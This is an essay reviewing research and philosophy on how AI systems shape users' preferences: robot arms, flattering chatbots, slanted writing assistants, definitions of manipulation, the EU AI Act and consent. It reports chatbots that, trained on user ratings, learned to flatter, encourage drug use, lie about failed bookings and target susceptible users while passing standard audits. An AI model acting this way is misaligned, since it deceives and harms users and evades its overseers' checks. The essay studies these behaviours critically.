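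In two of the four settings, the chatbot learned to agree with users. It encouraged those who wanted to take drugs or steal, and told those with extreme political opinions that they were right. In a third setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. It learned either to say that the booking had succeeded or to raise doubts about the trip, since a user who decides not to travel has no reason to complain about a missing ticket.

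The remaining setting has the same structure as the tray case. Simulated users were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly because they had enjoyed the experience. Williams and colleagues had programmed the users to enjoy it, a setup they call unrealistic.

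The researchers also made the drug and theft conversations more realistic by assuming that most users would prefer sound advice. Only a minority approved of being encouraged to use drugs or steal, and their descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to treat everyone else properly. Other differences in the descriptions worked as well, so the hints about gullibility were not necessary for this result.

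An audit based on averages would probably miss this targeting of susceptible users. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). The chatbot inferred from the text whom to target, whereas the robot in the two-bottle experiment had a built-in measure of adaptability.

Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety examples as a remedy, but this did little, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer people away from making them, which is harder to detect. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges did not make the chatbot significantly more harmful than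 training on one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, but it means their results show influence over a very short horizon.

### Objections to simulated users

Researchers assumed that opposing articles would polarise partisans and that some users would approve of bad advice, so the simulations can't show how many people react in these ways. They do show what a system learns if people react like this. The recommender learned to show left-wing readers right-wing articles, and the chatbot learned to talk travellers out of their trips, though nobody had told them to.

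Language models may also not imitate people's feedback well. Williams and colleagues accept this for some of their settings, but reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies. Such a minority plausibly exists, since people often like validation, judge advice before its consequences arrive and can't see everything a chatbot does. It is less certain that a chatbot could identify these people, because a language model wrote every simulated user's background, and real people may give weaker or less consistent signs of how suggestible they are.

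Experiments with real users would be more convincing, but Williams and colleagues point out that repeatedly training on people's feedback would be expensive and that testing some of their settings on them would be unethical. They instead cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which used real evaluators and found that training on human ratings can lead chatbots to mislead their raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions are correct. This study comes closest to showing both that training on approval produces influence and that the influence works on people.

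The evaluators formed false beliefs about particular answers but presumably still preferred correct ones, so the study is evidence for implicit influence on beliefs, not on preferences. Williams and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger with ordinary users, because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the individual evaluator and so can't tailor its replies. That is plausible, but users who need working code may check it more carefully than someone paid to rate it.

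### Writing assistants with a built-in slant

Experiments with writing assistants supply better evidence that people's opinions change, though the slant comes from the researchers and not from training.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. Afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the assistant that favoured social media said it was good for society, against 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved opinion in the other direction by a similar amount.

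The researchers waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the task, because asking earlier might have committed them to a view. The assistant had slightly changed those answers too. An auditor who asks users to recall their earlier preferences may therefore get answers that the system has influenced.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The researchers recorded the views of 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Participants who wrote with a slanted assistant moved from their earlier views towards the assistant's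 position, while those who wrote alone did not.

In the other experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those who had the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who didn't. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so something about writing with the assistant must have added to the effect of any new information. Opinions moved even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of its suggestions.

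Researchers have several explanations for this. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or the assistant's arguments may be fresher in their minds. They may also infer what they think from reading their own text, which resembles the learning rule of the simulated user in the tray task. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations, but their results make the rule more believable for opinions than it was for passers-by steering a robot arm.

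About three quarters of participants with a slanted assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the slant before they wrote, or telling them immediately afterwards, did not reduce the effect on their opinions. The researchers measured opinions only in the short term, so it is unclear whether the changes last.

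Ordinary assistants could have a similar effect if people accept text that doesn't quite express their views. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political questions, and Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT turned those opinions into text. The researchers asked participants to edit each text until it reflected what they thought. Participants made changes only 23 per cent of the time, and most of the changes were small. They may have let inaccurate texts stand, or most of the texts may have been accurate enough. The editing rate alone doesn't show that anyone's opinion changed.

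### Chatbots with secret instructions

Researchers have also given chatbots secret instructions to steer people. This is explicit influence, but the experiments usually include a comparison chatbot without such instructions, which shows what an ordinary system does.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people rated possible responses to invented financial or emotional problems before and after talking to a chatbot. In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases when the chatbot had a hidden aim, and in 12.8 per cent when it did not. Adding a set of psychological tactics to the instructions of the chatbot with the hidden aim made no difference. About the same share of people found the chatbot helpful with a hidden aim (86.4 per cent) as without one (87.1 per cent), so satisfaction,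 like trust in the two-bottle experiment, was a poor warning.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss an everyday question with OpenAI's GPT-4o and rate a related belief from 0 to 100 before and afterwards. When instructed to steer people towards something harmful, such as relying on the chatbot or spending more, the model moved their beliefs by about 10 points. When instructed to promote the user's interests, it had almost no effect, perhaps because people already held the beliefs it promoted. When the model had no instructions to steer people, beliefs moved by 1.4 points on average, and the median change was zero.

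That last result suggests that one conversation with an ordinary chatbot doesn't push people in a consistent direction. But individual changes had a standard deviation of 22 points, so many people moved a lot. If a chatbot made each person more certain of what they already believed, those changes would also largely cancel out in the average. An experiment that tests for movement in one direction is therefore poorly suited to detecting flattery.

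*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* also reports a null result. Fifty-two people had friendly conversations with a chatbot and, for comparison, kept a journal. Their general attitudes towards chatbots were almost identical in the two conditions ($p = 0.72$), and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect. Because the comparison measured what people thought of chatbots, it provides little evidence about whether the conversations changed their other opinions or what they wanted from life.

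People can be quick to defer to an AI system even on questions they can judge themselves. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether 12 faces were mostly happy or mostly sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33 per cent of trials where the system disagreed with them, and in 0.3 per cent where it agreed. These changes may only show deference on individual trials, but the researchers also recorded participants' judgements before they used the system, and report that interacting with it made people more biased.

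### Flattery

Flattery is a more natural test because researchers don't have to invent it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 widely used models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged the writer to be at fault, the models still sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

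They then measured the effect of flattery on people. In one experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that had been set either to flatter or not to. Afterwards, those who had talked to the flattering version were more convinced that they had been right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with 1,605 people and imaginary conflicts. The effects did not depend on whether the chatbot sounded warm or neutral, or on whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI system.

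The researchers made the chatbot flattering on purpose, but its behaviour was realistic because it endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial systems do. However, both groups talked to a chatbot and gave their ratings only afterwards, so part of the difference between them may exist because the other chatbot convinced people that they were wrong. A group that had no conversation would have shown how far each version moved people from where they started.

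The change was mainly in how people judged the conflict. Someone who values fairness may still value it but become surer that she was fair. An earlier version of the work, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues posted in 2025 under the same title, suggests this could happen because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. If so, reminding a user of the other side might change her mind again.

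The same version reports that people rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training on such ratings would favour flattery. People may have given the higher ratings simply because they enjoyed being agreed with, rather than because the chatbot had changed their minds. In that case the greater conviction would be a by-product of flattery that added nothing to the chatbot's reward, but it would still make people less willing to apologise.

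Flattery may also increase when developers train a model for something else. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a test in which researchers add a wrong belief to a question, such as "I think the answer is X", and check whether the model changes its answer to match. Models trained to sound warmer can become more likely to do so, even if user approval isn't part of the reward.

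The biologist Shaoshuai Meng, in a letter to *Science* titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, accepted that the experiments show a causal effect on people. But Meng questioned the human advice that the researchers had used for comparison, which came from highly rated online comments and from experts (Simanaitis Says, 2026). In their response, the researchers agreed that no single comparison is ideal, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. The lack of an ideal comparison weakens the claim that chatbots flatter 49 per cent more than they should, but it matters much less for the experiments with participants, which compared two versions of a chatbot.

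### Signs in longer conversations

Laboratory conversations last a few minutes, but some people talk to chatbots for months. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI use, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tended to continue for longer when chatbots endorsed a user's delusions or told her that her ideas had grand significance. Training a chatbot with a reward for long conversations could therefore favour these replies, even if the reward had no explicit connection to delusions.

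The correlation doesn't show that the replies kept people talking. Someone with a delusion may both talk longer and press the chatbot harder to agree, and a long conversation gives the chatbot more opportunities to endorse something. An auditor with access to the logs could compare how long people continued after an endorsement with how long similar users continued after a neutral reply at the same point in the conversation. To find out whether the endorsements also strengthened the delusion, the auditor would need a measure of what each person believed before the conversation.

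## Judging whether unintended influence is manipulation

Whether implicit influence is manipulation depends on the definition, and definitions differ most on whether manipulation requires intent. The answer has practical consequences because people usually mean "manipulation" as a criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) also reports a common view that manipulation undermines the validity of consent.

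Three systems make good test cases. The tray arm pulls towards the tray with room until the user wants that tray too. The bottle arm keeps heading for its own bottle if it estimates that the user is adaptable, and gives way if it estimates that she is stubborn. It is a useful comparison because its designers meant it to guide people. The flattering chatbot learns from users' ratings to agree with them, and after discussing a quarrel with it, they are more certain they were right. This example combines separate experiments, because the researchers who measured the effect on people had set their chatbot to flatter.

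### Four things an auditor can check

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* identifies four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It discusses how to measure each in an AI system but does not settle on a single definition.

Calculating the best policies or drawing an influence diagram can reveal an incentive, but an auditor has to look beyond the reward formula, because a language model that imitates internet text can pick up manipulative habits even if its objective doesn't involve readers. All three test systems have some incentive to influence people, although the bottle arm has one only with adaptable users. The chatbot has an incentive to flatter, but it has one to change people's minds only if they give better ratings afterward. An incentive does not prove manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it.

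In the paper's sense, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as planning or reasoning about how the behaviour affects some objective, so intent doesn't require a mind. Hal Ashton's definition has four conditions: the system had alternatives, it can observe when the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. A tray arm that plans with a model of the user's learning meets all four. It could have left her alone, it keeps an estimate of her goal, it predicts that pulling will change that goal, and the change raises its reward. A robot that has the same reward but treats her goal as fixed doesn't foresee the change, even if its pulling changes her just as much.

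An auditor can also test for intent from the outside, by changing how people respond and checking whether the system adapts. In the invented tray example, the planning robot pushes a user whose odds triple with each push, but gives up on one whose odds rise by only a fifth. Nothing else differs between the two users, so the robot must be pushing to change the goal. For the chatbot, an auditor could train one copy on simulated raters whose opinions can change during a conversation and another on raters whose opinions stay fixed. If both copies flattered equally, the most likely explanation would be that raters enjoy agreement and that any change in their opinions is a by-product.

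Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. An auditor could ask her, but she may be wrong about how the system works, and a question such as "Did the robot change your mind?" encourages her to say yes. It may be better to measure how well she understands the system. For example, she could watch recordings of other people using a robot arm and predict when it will pull and when it will follow. It would still be unclear how much she needs to understand, because she might feel every pull without knowing that the planner predicts the pulling will change her goal.

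The paper also uses awareness to separate manipulation from related kinds of influence. It classifies influence that a person knows about as persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. This seems too strict for a robot arm. A user who feels a gentle pull and gives in because she is tired has hardly been coerced, at least if coercion means leaving someone with only one acceptable option.

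The paper cites a definition of harm on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. The auditor therefore needs to estimate what would have happened without the action. That baseline can include bad changes, since some people become more polarised without a recommender. The tray arm does no obvious harm if its sensor is right and the user only wants a clear table, but it may harm her if she had reasons for her own arrangement. The evidence of harm is better for flattery, which made people less willing to apologise.

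### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. It can cost her money, but they consider the threat to her autonomy a deeper harm. If she knows that someone is trying to steer her, she can take this into account and resist; otherwise, she will think the decision is entirely her own. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* quotes a version of their definition that also requires the influence to be intentional.

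Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because some manipulation is visible. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk also objects that, on this view, a salesman's ploy would stop being manipulation as soon as the buyer saw through it. By the same reasoning, a robot's maker could stop its arm from manipulating people by explaining the arm's pull in the manual, without changing the arm. A defender of the view could accept this, because a user who understands the pull can correct for it, as passers-by did when a robot arm pulled them away from cups of sweets.

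Klenk views manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method reveals any reasons for it to her. The test is whether the influencer would have chosen the method even if it had revealed no reasons. By this test, parents who distract a small child into putting on a coat are manipulating the child, although Klenk suspects that such manipulation is often permissible.

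The tray arm fits this account well, if a planner can have aims. It would pull whether or not the pull made the user look and see that her tray was full. If it also had a lamp that could shine on the full tray, it would use the lamp if that were the easiest way to end the disagreement, but not to show her the reason.

Klenk doubts that machines can aim to reveal reasons, because most of them cannot understand causes. This argument is less convincing now that language models can find and explain reasons. But a chatbot trained on approval will learn to give reasons when that gets good ratings and to flatter when flattery gets better ones, so its influence can still be careless in Klenk's sense.

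Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from ideals for a person's state of mind. Her beliefs should be true and she should attend to the relevant ones, her desires should fit what she thinks she has most reason to do, and her emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating her means trying to make her fall short of these ideals. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail, believing that sadness is the right response, is trying to influence the listener's feelings but is not manipulating her. Noggle calls this sort of influence "non-rational counselling".

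Noggle's definition depends on what the influencer believes the ideals to be. Noggle compares this with lying, where a person says what she believes to be false, even if it turns out to be true. Without this condition, people could manipulate others unknowingly, and a rule against manipulation would forbid something they couldn't tell they were doing. The definition therefore excludes unintended manipulation. An engineer who believes that a tray has room has not manipulated anyone, even if a faulty sensor makes the arm pull users towards a full one.

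According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle proposed a broader theory in 2025, in which manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's own better judgement. Flattery that makes someone overconfident works this way, whether or not anyone intends it.

Other philosophers count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation. In an example from medical ethics, a patient takes a drug because refusing would upset the doctor. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward. The bottle arm puts similar pressure on an adaptable user, who can have her own bottle first only if she keeps resisting the robot.

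### Where the verdicts differ

The table assumes that the designers of both arms sincerely believe the robot's choice is better, but the researchers in the bottle experiment knew that neither bottle was better. Under Noggle's account, the experiment could count as manipulation if the researchers meant participants to believe that one was.

| Account | Tray arm | Bottle arm | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
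| Susser and colleagues: hidden, intentional influence that exploits a weakness | No, since nobody intended to hide the influence | Probably not, since users can see the arm resisting them | No, since nobody intended the influence |
| Klenk: influence that is careless about reasons | Yes, if a planner can have aims | Yes, because the designers wanted people to switch and chose a method that shows them no reason | Yes, if training gives the chatbot the aim of winning approval |
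| Noggle: trying to make someone fall short of an ideal | No | No | No, unless someone wants users to be overconfident |
| Pressure short of coercion | Possibly, because resisting is tiring | Yes, for adaptable users | No |
| All four features required | No, if the user is no worse off | No, because the harm is slight and the influence visible | Unclear, because nobody has shown intent to change users |

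Given the same facts about each system, the accounts reach different conclusions, mostly because they disagree about intent. Suppose the chatbot's maker noticed that users who feel vindicated come back more often, and told its engineers to preserve the effect and keep quiet about it. The chatbot's replies and the damage to users' friendships could be exactly the same. But the influence would now be intentional and hidden, as Susser and colleagues require for manipulation. If the company also thought its users were wrong to feel vindicated, the case would meet Noggle's definition too.

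*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* argues that a definition of manipulation that leaves out intent is too broad. During training, a system may try something at random that turns out to be covert, harmful and well rewarded. If the system doesn't repeat the act consistently, it seems accidental, but the definition would still count it as manipulation. A definition that includes intent avoids this problem, but researchers haven't agreed how to measure intent.

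The philosopher Marcia Baron's view, which the same paper describes, may suit companies better. Baron argues that a manipulator need not be aware of any intent to manipulate, and that it is enough to pursue an aim while being reckless about how one achieves it. A team that trains a chatbot on ratings and fails to foresee flattery may have made an honest mistake, but it is harder to excuse one that knows about the experiments on flattery and trains on ratings again without testing for it. On this view, the auditor has to find out what the designers knew and checked, which is usually easier than finding out what a neural network intends.

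An auditor could also avoid the word "manipulation" and report on incentives, intent, covertness and harm separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill recommends something similar for applied ethics, where agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that kind of influence is a problem.

### Small effects on many people

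Some political philosophers argue that looking for individual victims misses a larger problem. An automated system may have only a small chance of changing any one person's decision, and the decision may hardly matter to her. Across a population, the same system could still swing an election or put a competitor out of business. They object mainly to the power this gives whoever controls the system, especially when outsiders can't find out how well it works.

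Robots could raise the same concern. If one manufacturer supplied bottle arms to thousands of care homes, its engineers' choice of reward values would determine how much say easily led residents had over their own rooms. No resident could discover this from her own sessions. The tray arm could make many people's homes more alike without those people minding much. A chatbot that made its users slightly less willing to apologise would also affect people who had never used it.

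This argument doesn't show that each user has suffered a serious wrong. Trying to influence someone seems less disrespectful to her when the attempt has a one in a thousand chance of working than when it is almost certain to work. But even if every user agreed to the influence, we would still have to ask whether one company should have so much power over all of them.

### Whether the influence is harmless

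Designers can reply that every helper influences people. A carer who moves a cup closer makes someone more likely to drink, and a robot arm has to move somehow. If the user gets what she needs with less effort, it is hard to see what she has lost.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the point about inevitability with an example. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into each other. A man on his way to a job interview takes advantage of this to bump a rival out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse what he did.

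The designers have a partial defence, because only a deliberate bump counts as wrong in the example. Some of the tray arm's influence is like ordinary jostling, because the arm would have moved that way just to reach the tray. The rest is more like a deliberate bump, because the robot pulls harder when it predicts that the user will give in. An auditor can estimate this extra pulling by comparing the robot with one that treats the user's goal as fixed. No person decided on the extra pulling, but a designer who sees the comparison and leaves the robot unchanged has chosen to allow it.

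An influence can also benefit the user and still be manipulation. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone manipulates a friend into not returning to an abusive partner. This may be right on balance, but it would have been better to find another way. In the tray arm's case, a label reading "full" would have given the user the reason and left the choice to her. The case for pulling is much stronger when the user can't read a label or has only a second to react.

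Some systems also exist to influence their users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless if it didn't. A rule that treated all intentional influence as manipulation would classify this software as manipulative.

The boundary is especially hard to draw in care settings. HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy*, a guide to values in human-robot interaction, cites research in which participants were unsure where persuasion ended and acceptable guidance began. The guide also warns about gradually shaping people's preferences, particularly when they may find it harder to recognise or resist. The claim that implicit influence is harmless is fairly convincing for a tray that the user doesn't care about, but much less so for flattery, which people rate highly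 even though it may damage their relationships.

### What the law asks

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act avoids part of the dispute about intent. In the wording adopted in 2024, it bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must come from appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

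A company can't escape the ban just by showing that it didn't aim to distort behaviour, because the effect is enough. The Act's introductory notes add that the company need not have intended the harm. However, the ban covers only certain kinds of technique, and the word "purposefully" may still make intent relevant.

Both robot arms would probably fall outside the ban. They may lead people to choices they would not otherwise have made, but using a different tray or clearing the other bottle first is not significant harm. An arm that handled medicines could come closer to being banned if its influence led someone to take the wrong ones. A related ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. That list doesn't include being easily led, although many people who need assistive arms have disabilities.

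The flattering chatbot is harder to classify. Its flattery may impair a user's judgement of a quarrel, but if the user then fails to apologise, that is unlikely to count as significant harm. The chatbots that learned to encourage simulated users to take drugs could meet the harm condition if they did the same to real people. People could still dispute whether encouragement that emerged from training was "purposefully manipulative". Anyone assessing a real product would also have to check the European Commission's guidelines and any later amendments.

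*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* reports that manipulating a financial market must be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom. Most American law on deceptive trading doesn't require intent, but courts still treat it as key evidence, and there is little precedent for what intent means in an algorithm.

Personalisation makes enforcement harder still. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would have understood an advertisement, but this test is hard to apply to a message tailored to one person at one moment. The company may also be unable to recover every version it showed. With the bottle arm, an investigator would likewise struggle to work out which users the robot had pushed and why, unless the manufacturer had logged the robot's changing estimates of each user's adaptability.

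## Obtaining consent to a change in one's own preferences

Someone who signs up for a wine-tasting course expects her tastes to change and has little reason to complain when they do. If people agreed in the same way to let a robot arm or a chatbot change their preferences, it would matter much less whether philosophers call the influence manipulation. Such agreement is hard to obtain when the influence is implicit. Nobody planned the change, so nobody asked about it beforehand, and anyone who approves it afterwards is judging it with preferences that have already changed.

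Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She may simply have changed her mind. But suppose the developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it had learned that soothing her worries satisfied her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. It gradually comes to support her unhealthy diet, and she ends up truly content, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

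If Alice's latest request always counts, the assistant can get her permission by changing her preferences until she gives it. But she could never change her mind if only her original request counted, even after a doctor tells her that she has recovered. Whether her request for fast food should count depends on how she came to want it, which the request doesn't show.

### Knowing what there is to agree to

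A surgeon can describe an operation before asking a patient to agree to it, but designers who don't know that their assistant has learned to soothe people can't describe that influence to users. They can still disclose what they have checked. For example, if they compared their robot arm with one that treats the user's goal as fixed, and found that theirs pulls harder when it expects the user to give in, they can tell users that. If they haven't looked for influence, they should say so. If they discover an influence after release, they have to ask for consent again, because the earlier agreement doesn't cover it.

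Users can't be expected to notice changes in their own preferences. Tian and colleagues' robot taught people to steer a drifting arm, and they improved but did not report a significant improvement. Alice would have even less to notice, because each reassuring reply would look like ordinary kindness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love as changing people in a similarly gradual way. Having coffee or dinner with a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, but decades later the couple may want things they could not have imagined at the start. At no point could anyone have asked them to agree to the whole change. An assistant that changes its user a little each day raises the same difficulty, though its maker could compare her with how she was at the start.

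### Approval after the change

Asking people afterwards is attractive because by then they know what the change is like. Alice may have been right to relax. If the assistant had shown her normal test results, her contentment would rest on good evidence. But an assistant that soothes her because soothing makes her more satisfied would have the same reason to do so if the results were bad.

Being glad of a change is also weaker support for it than it seems. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) examines the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it, so I'll do it". Suppose a reader is choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel. She strongly prefers the romance now, but she knows she will get so caught up in either book that she will be glad she chose it. Her future gladness supports both choices equally, so it gives her no reason to overrule her present preference and read the thriller.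 Similarly, if the assistant had kept encouraging Alice to eat well, she might have ended up just as glad of that.

This reasoning can mislead the reader even when she has no current preference. Suppose a bleak book would leave her miserable, but she would then think reading a cheerful one would have been even worse. The cheerful book would leave her happy with her choice. She would be glad of either choice, but the cheerful book is clearly better. Pettigrew argues that she should compare how much she would value the bleak book after reading it with how much she would value the cheerful book after reading that one instead. An auditor who asks a robot arm's users whether they are glad of their new habits therefore also needs to know how satisfied similar users are with an arm that left their habits alone.

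The law faces a similar difficulty. One way to judge a legal intervention in people's lives is to ask whether it makes them better off in their own judgment. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that this test gives no single answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with whichever option they choose.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster gave another reason to distrust later approval. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes declares them sour and stops wanting them. Elster called this adaptive preference formation, in which people unknowingly adjust their preferences to what they believe they can't have. A robot arm could cause this in its user by making the left tray tiring to reach. Unlike the fox, which couldn't lower the vine, the arm's maker could remove the obstacle.

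Elster accepted that people may adjust their preferences deliberately, which he called character planning. For example, a violinist who loses the use of a hand might set out to become a devoted listener. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that Elster never properly explained why this is better than the fox deciding that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Being conscious of the process can't be the whole difference, because people don't usually make themselves hungry or sleepy on purpose, and nobody thinks those desires threaten their autonomy.

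It also isn't enough for a person to approve of the preference she ends up with. Colburn cites a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she were more obedient. It isn't at all clear that she would be more autonomous if she followed her wish to be obedient. Colburn argues that adaptive preferences result from covert influence, meaning that they have an explanation the person is necessarily unaware of, so she has not decided on them for herself.

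One way to apply this idea would be to explain to a user exactly how the arm changed her preference and see whether she keeps it. If she drops it, it probably depended on her not knowing how it was changed. If she keeps it, the result is harder to interpret, because the same influence may have removed her reason to object. Alice, for example, no longer worries about her health, so she could learn everything about how the assistant soothed her and not mind.

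### Agreement before the change

Asking beforehand avoids this problem, since the system hasn't yet affected the answer. But the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some changes are impossible to assess in advance. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what it is like, which she couldn't have learned any other way, and also changes her core preferences. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. Someone without children doesn't know what parenthood will be like for her, and by the time she does, she may be judging it by different preferences. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (Sebo and Paul, 2021) says that this limits people's ability to make informed plans.

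Several philosophers reply that people can know more about what an experience will be like than Paul allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that parenthood would not then be transformative for that person, because the relevant change had happened earlier. Amy Kind argues that imagining an unfamiliar experience is a matter of degree, so a person with a good imagination can draw on babysitting to imagine parenthood.

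That answer protects the definition, but it also means fewer choices will count as transformative. Swapping one tray for another clearly isn't transformative. A disabled person who has lived with carers for years already knows what it is like when someone else decides where her things go, so she can probably give informed consent to a robot arm that might change how she arranges them. But a first robot arm may be transformative for someone if it lets them eat alone after years of being fed.

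Other users' experience could also help her decide, but an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss shows why it might mislead her. Suppose half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one can't conclude that she has a 50 per cent chance of finding the experience miraculous. The arm in the two-bottle experiment poses the same problem, because it pushed adaptable users and gave way to stubborn ones. A new user who doesn't know which kind she is can't rely on what the average user reports. The maker could give her separate figures for each kind of user and let her try the arm before she decides.

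### How much each self should count

Asking people before or after a change would be easier to justify if we knew how much weight to give each version of them. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer being unmarried, and that if she stays unmarried she will prefer being married. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, proposes that each possible self should judge only the life it leads. On this view, we should compare how much the married self would favour her married life with how much the unmarried self would favour her unmarried one. The attitudes she would have in one life have no bearing on how good the other life would be for her.

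Suppose Alice would rate her life at 6 if she ate well and at 8 if she stopped worrying instead (the numbers are invented). While she is still worried, she rates the fast-food life at −10. Bykvist's rule compares the 6 with the 8 and leaves out the −10, so it appears to favour soothing her.

Bykvist could resist this conclusion in two ways. He assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, and sets aside conflicts between earlier and later attitudes. He also counts only attitudes that are rational, autonomous and authentic. If the assistant's soothing made Alice's contentment less than autonomous, the 8 would not count. But then we would have to decide whether the influence was legitimate before applying the rule, so we couldn't use the rule to decide it.

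Even a correct judgement about which life is better for Alice would not amount to her consent. A surgeon wrongs a patient by performing an operation she refused, even if it makes her healthier.

Pettigrew gives past and present selves a say as well. On this view, a person should choose the option with the highest weighted average of the values that her past, present and future selves place on it. One example concerns Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. Her past and present selves value the police job at 2 and the conservation job at 6. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and her later self will value the job at 18. The value of the conservation job will stay at 6. If $w$ is the weight of her later self in the police, and the weights add up to 1, joining the police is better when

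$$2(1-w) + 18w > 6, \qquad \text{that is, when } w > \tfrac14 .$$

One worry is that a system could justify almost any change by making the later self happy enough. If joining the police would raise Aneri's later value to 82 instead of 18, giving her later self a weight of just over 0.05 would be enough to justify joining. Pettigrew answers that a self should count for less the further its values are from those of the person choosing. As the later self becomes more extreme, its weight falls, which can offset its greater enthusiasm.

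This works less well against gradual change. Suppose the assistant asks Alice each week to approve a slight relaxation of her diet. Her values change little from one week to the next, so she may reasonably give next week's self a high weight and agree. After a year, she could be on a diet she would originally have rejected. An auditor can guard against this by also comparing the latest change with what Alice wanted at the start.

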